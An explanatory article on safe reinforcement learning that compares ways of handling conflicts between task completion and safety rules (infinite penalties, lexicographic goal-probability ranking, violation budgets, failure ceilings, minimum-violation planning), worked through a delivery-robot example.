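# Task completion versus safety in reinforcement learning when no policy can satisfy both

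## The conflict, the terms and one worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train robots and driving software, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models. The designer writes an objective, a formula that scores behaviour, and a training algorithm searches for the behaviour with the best score. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty, delayed consequences, constraints and limited information.

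Most tasks come with rules. A delivery robot, for example, should reach its destination and keep out of certain areas. When some behaviour does both, a vague objective is often good enough. When no behaviour is certain to do both, the formula for the objective determines which takes priority, even if the designer never considered the question.

Researchers usually handle the conflict between task completion and safety in one of five ways. They assign an infinite penalty to failing the task, assign a finite penalty to each rule violation, rank one aim strictly above the other, set a limit on violations, or end the run as soon as a violation happens. These methods can all produce the same behaviour on an easy task, but they often produce different behaviour when the two aims really conflict. The differences are large enough that a designer should know them before choosing a method.

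### Policies, returns and budgets

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The learner and decision maker is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, in the terms of the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent observes a state (the robot's position, say) and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. "Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the model as a tuple

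$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, H, r, \gamma, \rho \rangle$$

with a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a)$, an episode length $H$, a reward function $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for every action. If one of those probabilities is always 1, the policy involves no randomness. An episode, or rollout, is one run of the agent from a starting state until it reaches the goal, time runs out or something cuts the run off. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

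$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma^h$ discounts a reward that is $h$ steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. With $\gamma = 1$, the timing of a reward makes no difference.

For a robot that has somewhere to be, costs are handier than rewards. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, work with problems in which every action has a cost, certain states are goals, and an agent that reaches a goal stays there and pays nothing more. If $c_t$ is the cost of the action at step $t$, the cost of a policy from state $s$ is the expected total, with no discounting:

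$$J^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\,\right]$$

The second number is the goal probability $P^{\pi}(s)$, the probability that an agent following $\pi$ from $s$ ever reaches a goal. It is the sum over all $t$ of the probability that the agent first reaches a goal at step $t$. A state is a dead end if even the best policy has goal probability zero from it, as when a robot is lying on its back in a ditch.

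Neither number keeps track of rules. The crude way to bring them in is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks one, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, point out how awkward this is to tune: a trivial penalty may not make the agent careful at all, and an excessive one may make it too conservative to explore. A constrained MDP keeps the two accounts apart. In the version that Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, use, a safety cost $C$ is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 everywhere else, and the designer sets a limit, here $d$, on its expected total:

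$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, C(s_t)\right] \le d$$

A violation is a step on which the agent breaks the rule, so with $\gamma = 1$, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected number of violations. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, and defines the feasible policies as those that meet every limit. If no policy meets every limit, the problem is infeasible.

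The budget $d$ limits an average, so a single run can go far over it if enough other runs stay under. Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some of them much stricter than this one. A designer can cap the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, or require every run's total to stay within the budget with probability 1. A designer can also limit the cost at each step instead of the total. Zhang and colleagues show how the per-step limit relates to the budget. If the expected cost never exceeds $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)d$ on any step, the discounted total cannot exceed $d$, because the terms $\gamma^t \epsilon$ add up to at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $d = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 0.01 per step. The converse is false, since a policy can stay within the total budget and still use most of it in one step.

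### How task and rules come to conflict

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, start from a car that has broken down in the lane ahead of an autonomous vehicle. If the vehicle stays between its lane boundaries it cannot pass, and if it passes it leaves the lane. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, had described the same predicament more than a decade earlier, with a blocked right lane. Their general statement of it is a goal that becomes feasible only if the vehicle can break some of the rules for a while. (Only some: their car may leave its lane but must avoid collisions at all times.)

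Every route to the goal breaks a rule, and a planner with a good map could work out which one before setting off, so the conflict is not a matter of chance. It is also temporary. The rule "Always travel in right lane" works whenever the right lane is clear, so Halder and colleagues describe such specifications as conflicting conditionally. They consider it impractical to list all the exceptions in advance because the combinations quickly become too many to enumerate.

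Chance can create a conflict even when a route that follows the rules exists. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where even climbers with the best possible plan can die on the way, so no policy has goal probability 1. In a milder example, someone has a ticket for a concert in another city and only remembers it on the day. A hired jet will almost certainly get them there in time, but it is very expensive. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but they will miss the concert if they miss the connection. If we replace the jet's high price with a rule against private jets, the example becomes a conflict between task and safety, because the dependable route breaks the rule and the permitted route may fail.

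Unlike the blocked lane, where no run is both complete and free of violations, the layover allows plenty of runs that are both. If the connection holds, the traveller hears the concert and has broken nothing. But no policy can guarantee this beforehand, and an objective has to score policies rather than individual runs that turn out well by luck.

Finally, a designer can create a conflict by setting the budget too low. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines this kind of conflict formally. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which is roughly a record of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of occupancy measures that are possible in the environment, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set that meets the designer's specifications, the problem is infeasible when the two sets have no member in common,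 $\mathcal{C} \cap \mathcal{D} = \emptyset$. This can happen even when the road is clear and the robot is reliable, and a slightly larger budget might remove the conflict.

An agent that fails at its task while avoiding danger is weak evidence that no policy can satisfy both. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for infeasibility, improper constraint design and imperfect policy solving, and the second is a fault of the training. Mani and colleagues, for example, trained a standard deep-learning agent in *Island Navigation*, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal square and where stepping into water brings a penalty and ends the episode. The agent soon began moving back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until the episode hit the limit of 100 steps. It avoided the water but did not consistently reach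 the goal. When Mani and colleagues gave the same kind of agent its distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it converged to an optimal policy. The task and the safety rule were therefore compatible all along, since water ends the episode and any run that reaches the goal must have avoided it.

Very tight budgets make the two explanations hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues report that when the budget is close to zero, the agent often either stops improving or ends up over budget. They attribute this to how easy such a limit is to break in an episode of thousands of steps. That could happen whether or not the problem is feasible.

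Some of the theory removes part of the difficulty by assuming at the start that one of the two requirements can be met. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the safety constraint stays feasible in every episode of learning, conditional on a success event from an earlier lemma. The proof assumes that the designer begins with at least one policy whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin. Reyes Castro and colleagues instead assume that the vehicle can reach its goal, and allow it to break rules. Both assumptions are reasonable for their purposes, but a designer who uses either method also accepts its assumption about which requirement can be met.

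### The delivery robot

A small example shows the conflict. A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a yard to a door. Part of the yard is closed to robots, and each step there is a violation. The robot picks one of four policies at the start, possibly at random, and keeps to it.

*Wait* gives up at once. *Direct* goes straight through the closed part in 4 steps, with violations on steps 1, 2 and 3, and always arrives. *Detour* takes a longer route of 10 steps, with one violation on step 5 where it crosses a corner of the closed part, and always arrives. *Ledge* avoids the closed part by taking a narrow ledge in 6 steps, and arrives with probability 0.8. Otherwise the robot gets stuck, which is a dead end. Each step has a cost of 1, and a run on the ledge counts as 6 steps whether or not the robot reaches the door.

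| Policy | Steps | Violations | Violates on steps | Goal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Direct | 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Detour | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Ledge | 6 | 0 | none | 0.8 |

No row combines zero violations with a goal probability of 1, and choosing among the rows at random doesn't help. Suppose the robot chooses Wait, Direct, Detour and Ledge with probabilities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$. It reaches the goal with probability $b + c + 0.8e$, which equals 1 only if $a = e = 0$. It avoids all violations with probability $a + e$, which equals 1 only if $b = c = 0$. The four probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, and therefore no policy is certain both to reach the goal and to avoid violations.

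The same algebra gives the trade-off between reaching the goal and obeying the rule. Let $v = b + c$ be the probability that a run contains at least one violation. The goal probability is then at most $v + 0.8(1 - v)$, or $0.8 + 0.2v$. A robot that never breaks the rule therefore arrives at most 80% of the time, and one that is certain to arrive must have $v = 1$, which means it breaks the rule in every run.

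Without the ledge, the yard would resemble the blocked lane, since both remaining routes to the door go through the closed part. The ledge adds a permitted route that can fail only by chance. A violation budget can still make the problem infeasible. If a designer requires guaranteed arrival and at most 0.5 expected violations per run, no policy meets both requirements, because only Direct, Detour and mixtures of the two guarantee arrival, and all of these average at least 1 violation per run.

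The table also shows how a limit on the average differs from a limit on every run. Consider a robot that picks Direct in one run out of three and Wait in the other two. Its expected number of violations is 1, the same as for Detour, so a budget of 1 on the expected total admits both. But this robot breaks the rule three times in a third of its runs, so a limit of 1 violation in *every* run admits Detour and excludes the mixture. The probability that the mixture violates the rule at all is 1/3, and this probability can never exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers can therefore replace a limit on the probability of any violation, which is hard to handle, with a limit on the expected count. The replacement is safe but can be needlessly strict. A designer willing to accept violations in 40% of runs would reject this mixture because its expected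 count of 1 is above 0.4.

Discounting gives later violations less weight, so it matters when violations happen as well as how many there are. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first step at full weight, Direct's violations add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Detour's single violation comes on step 5 and has a weight of $0.9^4$, about 0.66. A discounted budget of 0.7 would therefore allow Detour, even though Detour breaks the rule in every episode. Most people would probably not expect that from a budget below 1. The robot's totals are undiscounted unless a discount factor appears explicitly.

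### Two infinite costs rank nothing

Someone who wants the parcel at the door and the rule intact, and who doesn't want to put a price on either, may be tempted to make both kinds of failure infinitely expensive. Write $F$ for the failure cost, which the objective charges when an episode ends without the robot at the door, and $w$ for the violation cost, which it charges for each violation. The expected total cost of a policy is then

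$$\text{steps} + w \times \text{violations} + F \times (1 - \text{goal probability})$$

which comes to $F$ for Wait, $4 + 3w$ for Direct, $10 + w$ for Detour and $6 + 0.2F$ for Ledge.

Now let $F$ and $w$ both be infinite, and count zero times infinity as zero, so that a policy that never violates has no violation cost. Wait costs infinity because it always fails. Direct and Detour cost infinity because they always violate, even though one does so three times and the other once. Ledge costs infinity because a fifth of infinity is still infinity, and the same would be true if the ledge failed only once in a million runs. Random mixtures also cost infinity, since each of them sometimes fails or sometimes violates. Every policy therefore has the same expected cost, so minimising that cost gives no reason to choose one over another.

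Kolobov and colleagues describe this problem using the example of climbing Everest. If a climber's death has infinite cost and every policy carries some risk of death, then every policy has infinite expected cost, and minimising expected cost gives no way to choose between them. One infinite cost is enough to cause this on Everest because no policy is certain to reach the top. The yard example needs two, one for failing to arrive and one for committing a violation, because some policies are certain to arrive and others never commit a violation.

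The same point holds for more than four policies. Suppose some policy is certain to finish the task, never violates the safety constraint, and takes a finite number of steps on average. Its total cost is then finite, so the two infinite costs rule out the other policies, as the designer intended, and the step costs rank those that remain. If no such policy exists, every policy has infinite cost and they all tie, so the objective works only when task completion and safety don't conflict.

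This is easy to miss in code. Given a list of four infinities, Python's built-in `min` function raises no error and returns the first. The robot would wait if the policies were listed in the table's order and take the ledge if that order were reversed, so the programmer would unknowingly decide what it does by ordering the list.

Very large finite values of $F$ and $w$ restore a ranking. But when both are in the millions, the step counts hardly matter, and the comparison between Detour and Ledge depends almost entirely on whether $w$ is larger or smaller than $0.2F$. Setting both to one million just because it is a big round number still settles that comparison. Somebody has to decide how many violations a delivery is worth, even if the answer is "none" or "any number".

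## Infinite cost for failing the task

A designer can make the failure cost $F$ infinite and keep the violation cost $w$ finite. This gives a usable ranking in the yard, because the infinite cost rules out Wait and Ledge, which might not arrive, and the finite costs rank Direct and Detour.

An infinite cost for failure works here because two of the robot's policies are certain to arrive. If roadworks block both Direct and Detour, Wait and Ledge tie at infinity, as every policy does on Everest, even though Ledge delivers four parcels out of five and Wait never sets off. To avoid this problem, Kolobov and colleagues proposed in 2012 to compare policies by goal probability first, and by cost only when the goal probabilities are equal.

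### Shortest paths when the goal may be out of reach

The proposal extends the standard stochastic shortest path (SSP) model, in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1, and improper otherwise. An SSP requires that some policy be proper from every state, and that every improper policy have infinite expected cost from any state where it might miss the goal. The second condition holds automatically if each step outside the goal costs at least 1, because a run that never reaches the goal accumulates cost forever. An SSP therefore has an infinite failure cost built in, without an explicit $F$.

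Write $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The lowest achievable expected cost from each state, $J^*$, then satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$J^*(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,J^*(s')\Big]$$

Value iteration solves this equation by starting with a guess for every state, then repeatedly sweeping through the states and replacing each guess with the equation's right-hand side until the values settle. At a dead end they never settle, because each sweep adds the cost of one more step. Kolobov and colleagues point out that this breaks value iteration even when the agent could easily avoid the dead end, since the sweeps cover every state. A search that starts from a known initial state can cope with avoidable dead ends, because the search drops them from its plan as their costs rise. But if every policy may hit a dead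 end, the cost of the initial state also rises forever.

A discount factor would keep the totals finite, but it can also change which policy has the lowest cost. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run that incurs a cost of 1 per step forever has a total cost of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ instead of infinity. In the original yard with no roadworks and $w = 4$, if a robot that fails keeps incurring 1 per step, the discounted costs are 14.28 for Direct, 9.14 for Detour, 10 for Wait and only 5.75 for Ledge. The robot therefore takes the ledge and fails a fifth of the time, although two other policies never fail. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) makes the same objection in general terms, that discounted costs can draw the policy towards runs that miss the goal.

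### Goal probability first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues call their class of problems iSSPUDE, for an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty. (They also define a class with a finite penalty.) Each policy gets a pair of numbers instead of a single total:

$$\big(P^{\pi}(s),\; C^{\pi}(s)\big), \qquad C^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{total cost} \mid \text{the run reaches the goal}\big]$$

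One policy beats another if its goal probability is higher, or if the goal probabilities are equal and its cost $C$ is lower. This is a lexicographic order. If neither policy can reach the goal, there are no successful runs to average over, so Kolobov and colleagues set both costs to 0 and treat the policies as tied.

With roadworks on both routes, Ledge scores $(0.8, 6)$ and Wait scores $(0, 0)$, so Ledge wins. No infinity appears anywhere in the calculation.

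Teichteil-Königsbuch published the same ranking in the same year, and Kolobov and colleagues learned of it only after submitting their paper. Teichteil-Königsbuch's version is more general because its two numbers are finite for any policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, whether or not policies that miss the goal have infinite cost.

### The two-stage algorithm

Kolobov and colleagues find the best policy in two stages, first for the probability of reaching the goal and then for the cost. A small problem from Teichteil-Königsbuch's paper illustrates the steps. From the start, two actions, with costs 1 and 2, each lead to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a halfway point with probability 0.1. From the halfway point, one more step of cost 1 leads to the goal or to a dead end, with probability 0.5 each. A third action from the start earns 1 but leads to the dead end with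 probability 0.9 and to the halfway point with probability 0.1. The agent can also stay where it is, at a cost. If each step in the dead end costs 1, every policy has infinite expected cost.

The first stage finds the best goal probability from each state, $P^*$, which is 1 at a goal and elsewhere satisfies

$$P^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,P^*(s')$$

Here $P^*$ is 0 at the dead end, 0.5 at the halfway point and $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ at the start.

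Next, the algorithm keeps only the actions that attain this maximum. The low-cost and high-cost actions both give 0.95, so it keeps both. The tempting action gives $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the algorithm removes it, regardless of its reward.

The second stage has to average costs over successful runs only, and it does so by changing the transition probabilities. For each remaining action it uses

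$$T^*(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

This is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the run ends in success. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 go straight to the goal and 100 go to the halfway point, where 50 of them fail. That leaves 950 successes, of which 50, or about 5.3%, passed through the halfway point. The formula gives the same number, $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.95$. From the halfway point, the new probability of reaching the goal is $0.5 \times 1 / 0.5 = 1$, so the new probability of reaching the dead end is 0.

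Kolobov and colleagues prove that the result is an ordinary SSP, so value iteration can solve it. The cost from the halfway point is 1. The lower-cost action has a total cost of $1 + 0.053 \times 1$, or about 1.05, and the higher-cost action has a total of about 2.05, so the agent takes the lower-cost one.

After staying at the start for one step, an agent can still reach the goal with a probability of up to 0.95. Staying therefore attains the maximum goal probability, and the first stage keeps it as an option. Only the second stage removes it, because an agent that stays forever accumulates cost forever. A program that stopped after the first stage could therefore compute every goal probability exactly and still choose to stay at the start forever.

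### Why the first stage can stop at a wrong answer

Value iteration stops at a fixed point, a set of values that another sweep leaves unchanged. The cost equation of an SSP has only one fixed point, but the equation for $P^*$ can have many.

Go back to the yard with both routes blocked, and let the robot stand still for a step if it likes. Write $p$ for the value of the start and $d$ for the value of the place where the robot gets stuck. The equations are

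$$p = \max\{0.8 + 0.2d,\; p\}, \qquad d = d$$

The true answer is $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0$. But $d = d$ holds for any number, and setting both values to 1 also solves the equations. Value iteration that starts from 1 therefore stops at once, which makes delivery look certain and standing still look as good as walking. Standing still has no penalty when only the goal probability counts, so the equations can hold for values that assume eventual success even if the robot postpones it forever.

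Starting from 0 everywhere except the goal avoids this error, because the values then rise towards the smallest solution, which is the true one. However, *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) explains that they generally never reach it, so the program stops with an underestimate. A second iteration that comes down from above can show how large the error is. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) states that these upper values converge to the wrong solution if and only if the problem contains end components, which are groups of states where the agent can stay forever. Heuristic search, which saves time by exploring only promising states, also has to start from above, since too low a guess could make it miss a good route.

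*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) introduced a repair called FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"). When the values stop changing, the algorithm builds a graph of all the actions that look best under those values. It then searches the graph for traps, which are groups of states that contain no goal and that these actions never leave.

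In the yard, both values start at 1. The place where the robot gets stuck is a trap with no exit, so its value drops to 0. Another sweep gives $p = \max\{0.8, 1\} = 1$, which is still wrong. Standing still is now the only action that attains the maximum, so the start is also a trap. Its exit, the ledge, is worth 0.8, so $p$ drops to 0.8. The ledge and standing still now have equal value, so the graph has a path to the door and the search ends. With trap elimination, value iteration reaches $P^*$ from any starting values. Software that verifies probabilistic systems uses a similar repair, which *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes as a transformation of the end components that leaves the best goal probability unchanged.

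Kolobov and colleagues tested a heuristic-search version of the two-stage method on 21 problems from planning competitions, and it took at least ten times as long as a solver with a finite penalty. The gap was widest on problems where the goal could be reached with probability 1. On those problems the search starts with a value of 1 everywhere, which is already correct, but to confirm it the algorithm has to build a graph of every reachable state and every action. An ordinary SSP solver skips this work because it assumes that a proper policy exists, while the two-stage method has to prove it.

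### The choice in the yard

Now both routes are open again, and each violation adds $w$ to the cost. The table gives each policy's pair for two values of $w$.

| Policy | Goal probability | Cost of successful runs, $w = 4$ | Cost of successful runs, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 16 | 10 |
| Detour | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Ledge | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 (by convention) |

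Direct and Detour have the same goal probability, so the robot chooses between them by cost. With $w = 4$, it takes the detour, which costs 14 against 16 for the direct route. The costs are equal when $4 + 3w = 10 + w$, which gives $w = 3$. Below that, the robot goes straight through the closed part because the time saved outweighs the two extra violations. Ledge has the lowest cost per delivered parcel in both cases and breaks no rule, but the robot never considers its cost because its goal probability is lower.

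No value of $w$ changes that, so the robot may commit a huge number of violations for a tiny gain in the probability of success. Suppose the owner repairs the ledge so that it succeeds with probability 0.999. Roadworks close Direct again (otherwise the robot would take it), and the closed area grows until Detour takes 1,009 steps with 1,000 violations. At $w = 4$, Detour now costs 5,009 and Ledge costs 6. The robot still takes the detour, because Detour succeeds with probability 1. Over 1,000 deliveries, it delivers on average one more parcel than it would on the ledge and commits a million violations. If the ledge failed once in a million runs instead, the robot would commit a billion violations for each extra parcel.

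This is absurd for a parcel, and it is an imperfect match even for Everest, the case that Kolobov and colleagues had in mind. The goal there is the summit, so a climber who turns back for good has failed, and that outcome ranks no higher than death. Going on therefore ranks above going home as long as it offers any chance of the summit. A climber who put survival above everything would probably not be on the mountain. The yard has the same problem, because a robot that waits safely at the start has failed to deliver, just like one that lies broken below the ledge.

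The ranking can also change abruptly with a small change in probability. If the repaired ledge succeeded with probability exactly 1, the robot would switch to it and violations would fall from 1,000 per run to none. Real programs use approximate probabilities, so someone has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal. With a tolerance of 0.01, Ledge at 0.999 ties with Detour on success and wins because its cost is lower, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 it loses. The tolerance, which looks like a rounding detail, can therefore limit how much cost the robot will accept for a slightly better chance of success.

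### The costs of runs that fail

The second number in the pair covers only successful runs, because a failed run may go on forever and its cost would then make the number infinite again. Teichteil-Königsbuch also argues that the costs of failed runs are misleading. If the dead end in the small problem costs nothing instead of 1 per step, the ordinary expected cost is finite again for every policy that leaves the start. The tempting action then has the lowest expected cost, $-0.9$, even though it misses the goal 95% of the time.

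But the second stage then plans as if the robot never fails. Suppose the only open route is the original ledge, and the robot could spend one extra step switching on a warning light that protects people below if it falls. The light leaves the goal probability at 0.8 and raises the cost of a successful run from 6 to 7, so the best policy leaves it off. The algorithm also does not specify what the robot should do in dead ends. If the robot slips off the ledge and then drives around the closed area for 50 steps, it scores the same as if it had stopped where it fell. At a failure rate of 0.2, that averages 10 violations per run, more than three times as many as Direct.

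*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposes a criterion called "min-cost given max-prob" (MCMP), which still maximises goal probability first but includes failed runs in the average cost. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that the total stays finite because a run can end with a "giving up" action once it can no longer reach the goal, after which no further cost accumulates. In the small problem, the cheap action's cost rises from 1.05 to 1.1. MCMP counts harm on the way to failure, but the robot that drives around after its fall still incurs little or no cost for doing so.

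Otsubo (2024) argues in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* that policies that maximise goal probability can be too conservative. Otsubo instead lets the designer set a ceiling $\epsilon$ on the probability of failure and minimises cost among the policies that stay under it. The cost can be calculated with or without failed runs.

Otsubo tried this on a simulated robot that crosses a walled square with two obstacles while random errors disturb its steering. Any collision ends the run in failure. The ceiling was 5%, each policy ran 100,000 times, and costs were averaged over successful runs only. The policy that maximised goal probability usually took a long way round one of the obstacles. It collided 9 times and had an average cost of 19.34. The policy with the 5% ceiling cut across more often. Its average cost was 16.10, about 17% lower, but it collided 3,014 times,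 or in 3% of runs.

Otsubo then raised the cost per step after hitting the wall from 1 to 100. When the objective left out failed runs, wall collisions under the 5% ceiling barely changed, going from 279 to 264. When the objective counted failed runs, wall collisions fell from 250 to 0, because the robot incurs the cost of a step after the crash before it can give up. Collisions with the two obstacles rose from 2,764 to 3,083, so the robot failed about as often as before, but by hitting obstacles, which added less cost than hitting the wall. This difference would matter a great deal to a designer if the wall were a person.

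In the yard with its original numbers and $w = 4$, a ceiling of 0.2 allows Ledge, which is then the best policy, with a cost of 6. A ceiling of 0.1 rules out Ledge on its own but allows the robot to pick Ledge half the time and Detour the other half, which would average half a violation per run. Otsubo shows that optimal policies generally take this form, a random choice among fixed policies.

The ceiling also removes the jump. With the repaired ledge and the 1,000-violation detour, a ceiling of one failure in 1,000 runs lets the robot take the ledge every time and break no rules. At a ceiling of 0.0009, it takes the ledge in 90% of runs and averages 100 violations. The average returns to 1,000 only at a ceiling of 0. However, the designer is no longer guaranteed a policy. If both routes are blocked and the ledge succeeds only 80% of the time, no policy meets a ceiling of 5%, while ranking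 by goal probability still selects the ledge.

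## Finishing the task with the fewest violations

Even when the delivery robot puts goal probability first, its choice between Direct and Detour depends on the violation penalty $w$. The 2013 planner for self-driving cars by Reyes Castro and colleagues doesn't need this penalty. It considers only trajectories that reach the goal, narrows them to those that break the rules least, and picks the fastest of these. With the same priorities, the robot takes Detour, which has one violation to Direct's three, and would do so even if Detour took 10,000 steps.

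The ledge doesn't fit this method well. The planner's model is deterministic, so a route either reaches the goal or doesn't. If the robot's map shows the ledge as passable, the planner picks Ledge, which breaks no rule, and a fifth of the parcels never arrive. If the map shows the ledge as blocked, the planner can't choose Ledge.

### How the planner measures violations

As the car drives, the planner records a list of labels such as "right lane" or "sidewalk", and adds an entry only when the label changes. Each rule has a weight $\varpi$. To measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, the planner looks for entries it could delete so that the rest of the list obeys the rule. If $I$ is a set of such entries and $d_i$ is the time the car spends in entry $i$, the "level of unsafety" is

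$$\lambda = \min_{I} \sum_{i \in I} d_i\,\varpi$$

where the minimum covers every set of deletions that works. Reyes Castro and colleagues also define an untimed version without $d_i$, in which each deleted entry counts once, however long it lasts.

Choosing the timed or untimed measure can change the robot's route. Direct enters the closed part once and stays there for steps 1, 2 and 3. The untimed measure counts this as a single entry, so Direct and Detour get the same score, and the robot takes Direct because it is faster. The timed measure gives Direct 3 and Detour 1, so the robot takes Detour. If the corner on Detour's route is a flower bed, and the designer covers it with a separate rule of weight 4, Detour scores worse than Direct and the robot takes Direct again.

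| Measure | Direct | Detour | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries into the closed part | 1 | 1 | Direct |
| Steps in the closed part | 3 | 1 | Detour |
| Steps, with weight 4 for the flower bed | 3 | 4 | Direct |

Weights matter only between rules in the same priority class. The planner adds up the unsafety within each class, then compares the totals lexicographically, starting with the highest class. If the flower bed had its own class above the rest of the closed part, Detour would score $(1, 0)$ and Direct $(0, 3)$. The robot would then take Direct, even if that route took 300 steps in the closed part.

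To find routes, the planner samples random positions and connects each one to its neighbours with curves that the car can drive. It tracks the rules with automata, which are simple machines that read the labels one at a time and move between a finite number of states. Normally an automaton has no transition for a move that breaks the rule. Reyes Castro and colleagues add the missing transitions and give each one the weight $\varpi$, so that every trajectory has a path through the automaton. The lowest total weight among a trajectory's paths is its level of unsafety. They sketch a proof that the planner's trajectory converges to the optimal one, with probability approaching 1, as the number of samples grows.

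In simulations by Reyes Castro and colleagues, the top class contains a rule against driving on the sidewalk, and the next a rule against crossing a solid centre line. The lowest class penalises driving in the wrong direction, with weight 1 per unit of time, and crossing a dotted centre line, with weight 10 per crossing. In one scenario, two obstacles block the car's lane. With only the sidewalk and direction rules, the car passed the first obstacle, returned to its lane, and then crossed the line again to pass the second. When the dotted-line rule was added, the car stayed in the wrong lane between the obstacles. This scored 84.1, against 87.4 for the earlier route (lower is better). The margin is small enough that a somewhat lower weight on crossings would have sent the car back into its own lane, with less time on the wrong side of the road but more lane changes.

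A car that has to leave before the planner has had enough computing time can also break the rules far more than necessary. In another scenario, the best route after 60 seconds of computing had a score of 28.3 in the lowest class. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route with a score of 1.6, which broke the direction rule only slightly while turning into the lane.

Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. Driving at about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled vehicle, then returned to its own lane, although the fastest path round the bend would have cut through the oncoming lane.

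### Rewards for whole specifications

Some of the same researchers also developed a method for missions with several conflicting specifications, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how a run should unfold over time. An LTL formula combines simple statements, such as "the robot is at the door", with operators such as "not", "and", "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a program can check whether a run satisfies it.

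Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each formula $\phi_i$ a reward and look for the trajectory $\tau$ with the highest total:

$$\mathrm{Rew}(\tau) = \sum_{i\,:\,\tau \text{ satisfies } \phi_i} \mathrm{rew}(\phi_i)$$

The robot receives either the full reward for a formula or none of it. Suppose it earns 5 for eventually reaching the door and 2 for always staying out of the closed part. Direct and Detour both earn 5, because the first violation loses the 2 and further violations don't reduce the reward. This scoring makes sense for a sterile room, where the first breach does most of the damage, but much less sense for a speed limit.

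The task also isn't guaranteed to take priority over the rules. Wait earns 2, the reward for the rule. If the designer raised that reward to 6 and the ledge were closed, the robot would stay at the start. Several small rewards can have the same effect, since three rules worth 2 each add up to 6, more than the delivery earns. To make the task mandatory, the designer has to make its reward larger than the rewards for all the rules combined.

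### Relaxed automata in reinforcement learning

These two methods need a model of how the robot moves. A reinforcement learning agent can do without one, but it needs a reward that tracks the formula. The usual solution is to combine the MDP with an automaton.

A program first translates the formula into an automaton and marks some of its states as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton keeps returning to accepting states. The program then pairs every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton. For a robot that must visit room A and then room B, "in the corridor, A visited" and "in the corridor, A not visited" become two different states, so the policy can choose a different action in each. At every step, the environment moves according to the MDP's probabilities, and the automaton updates its state based on the new label. The agent earns a reward whenever the pair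 includes an accepting state.

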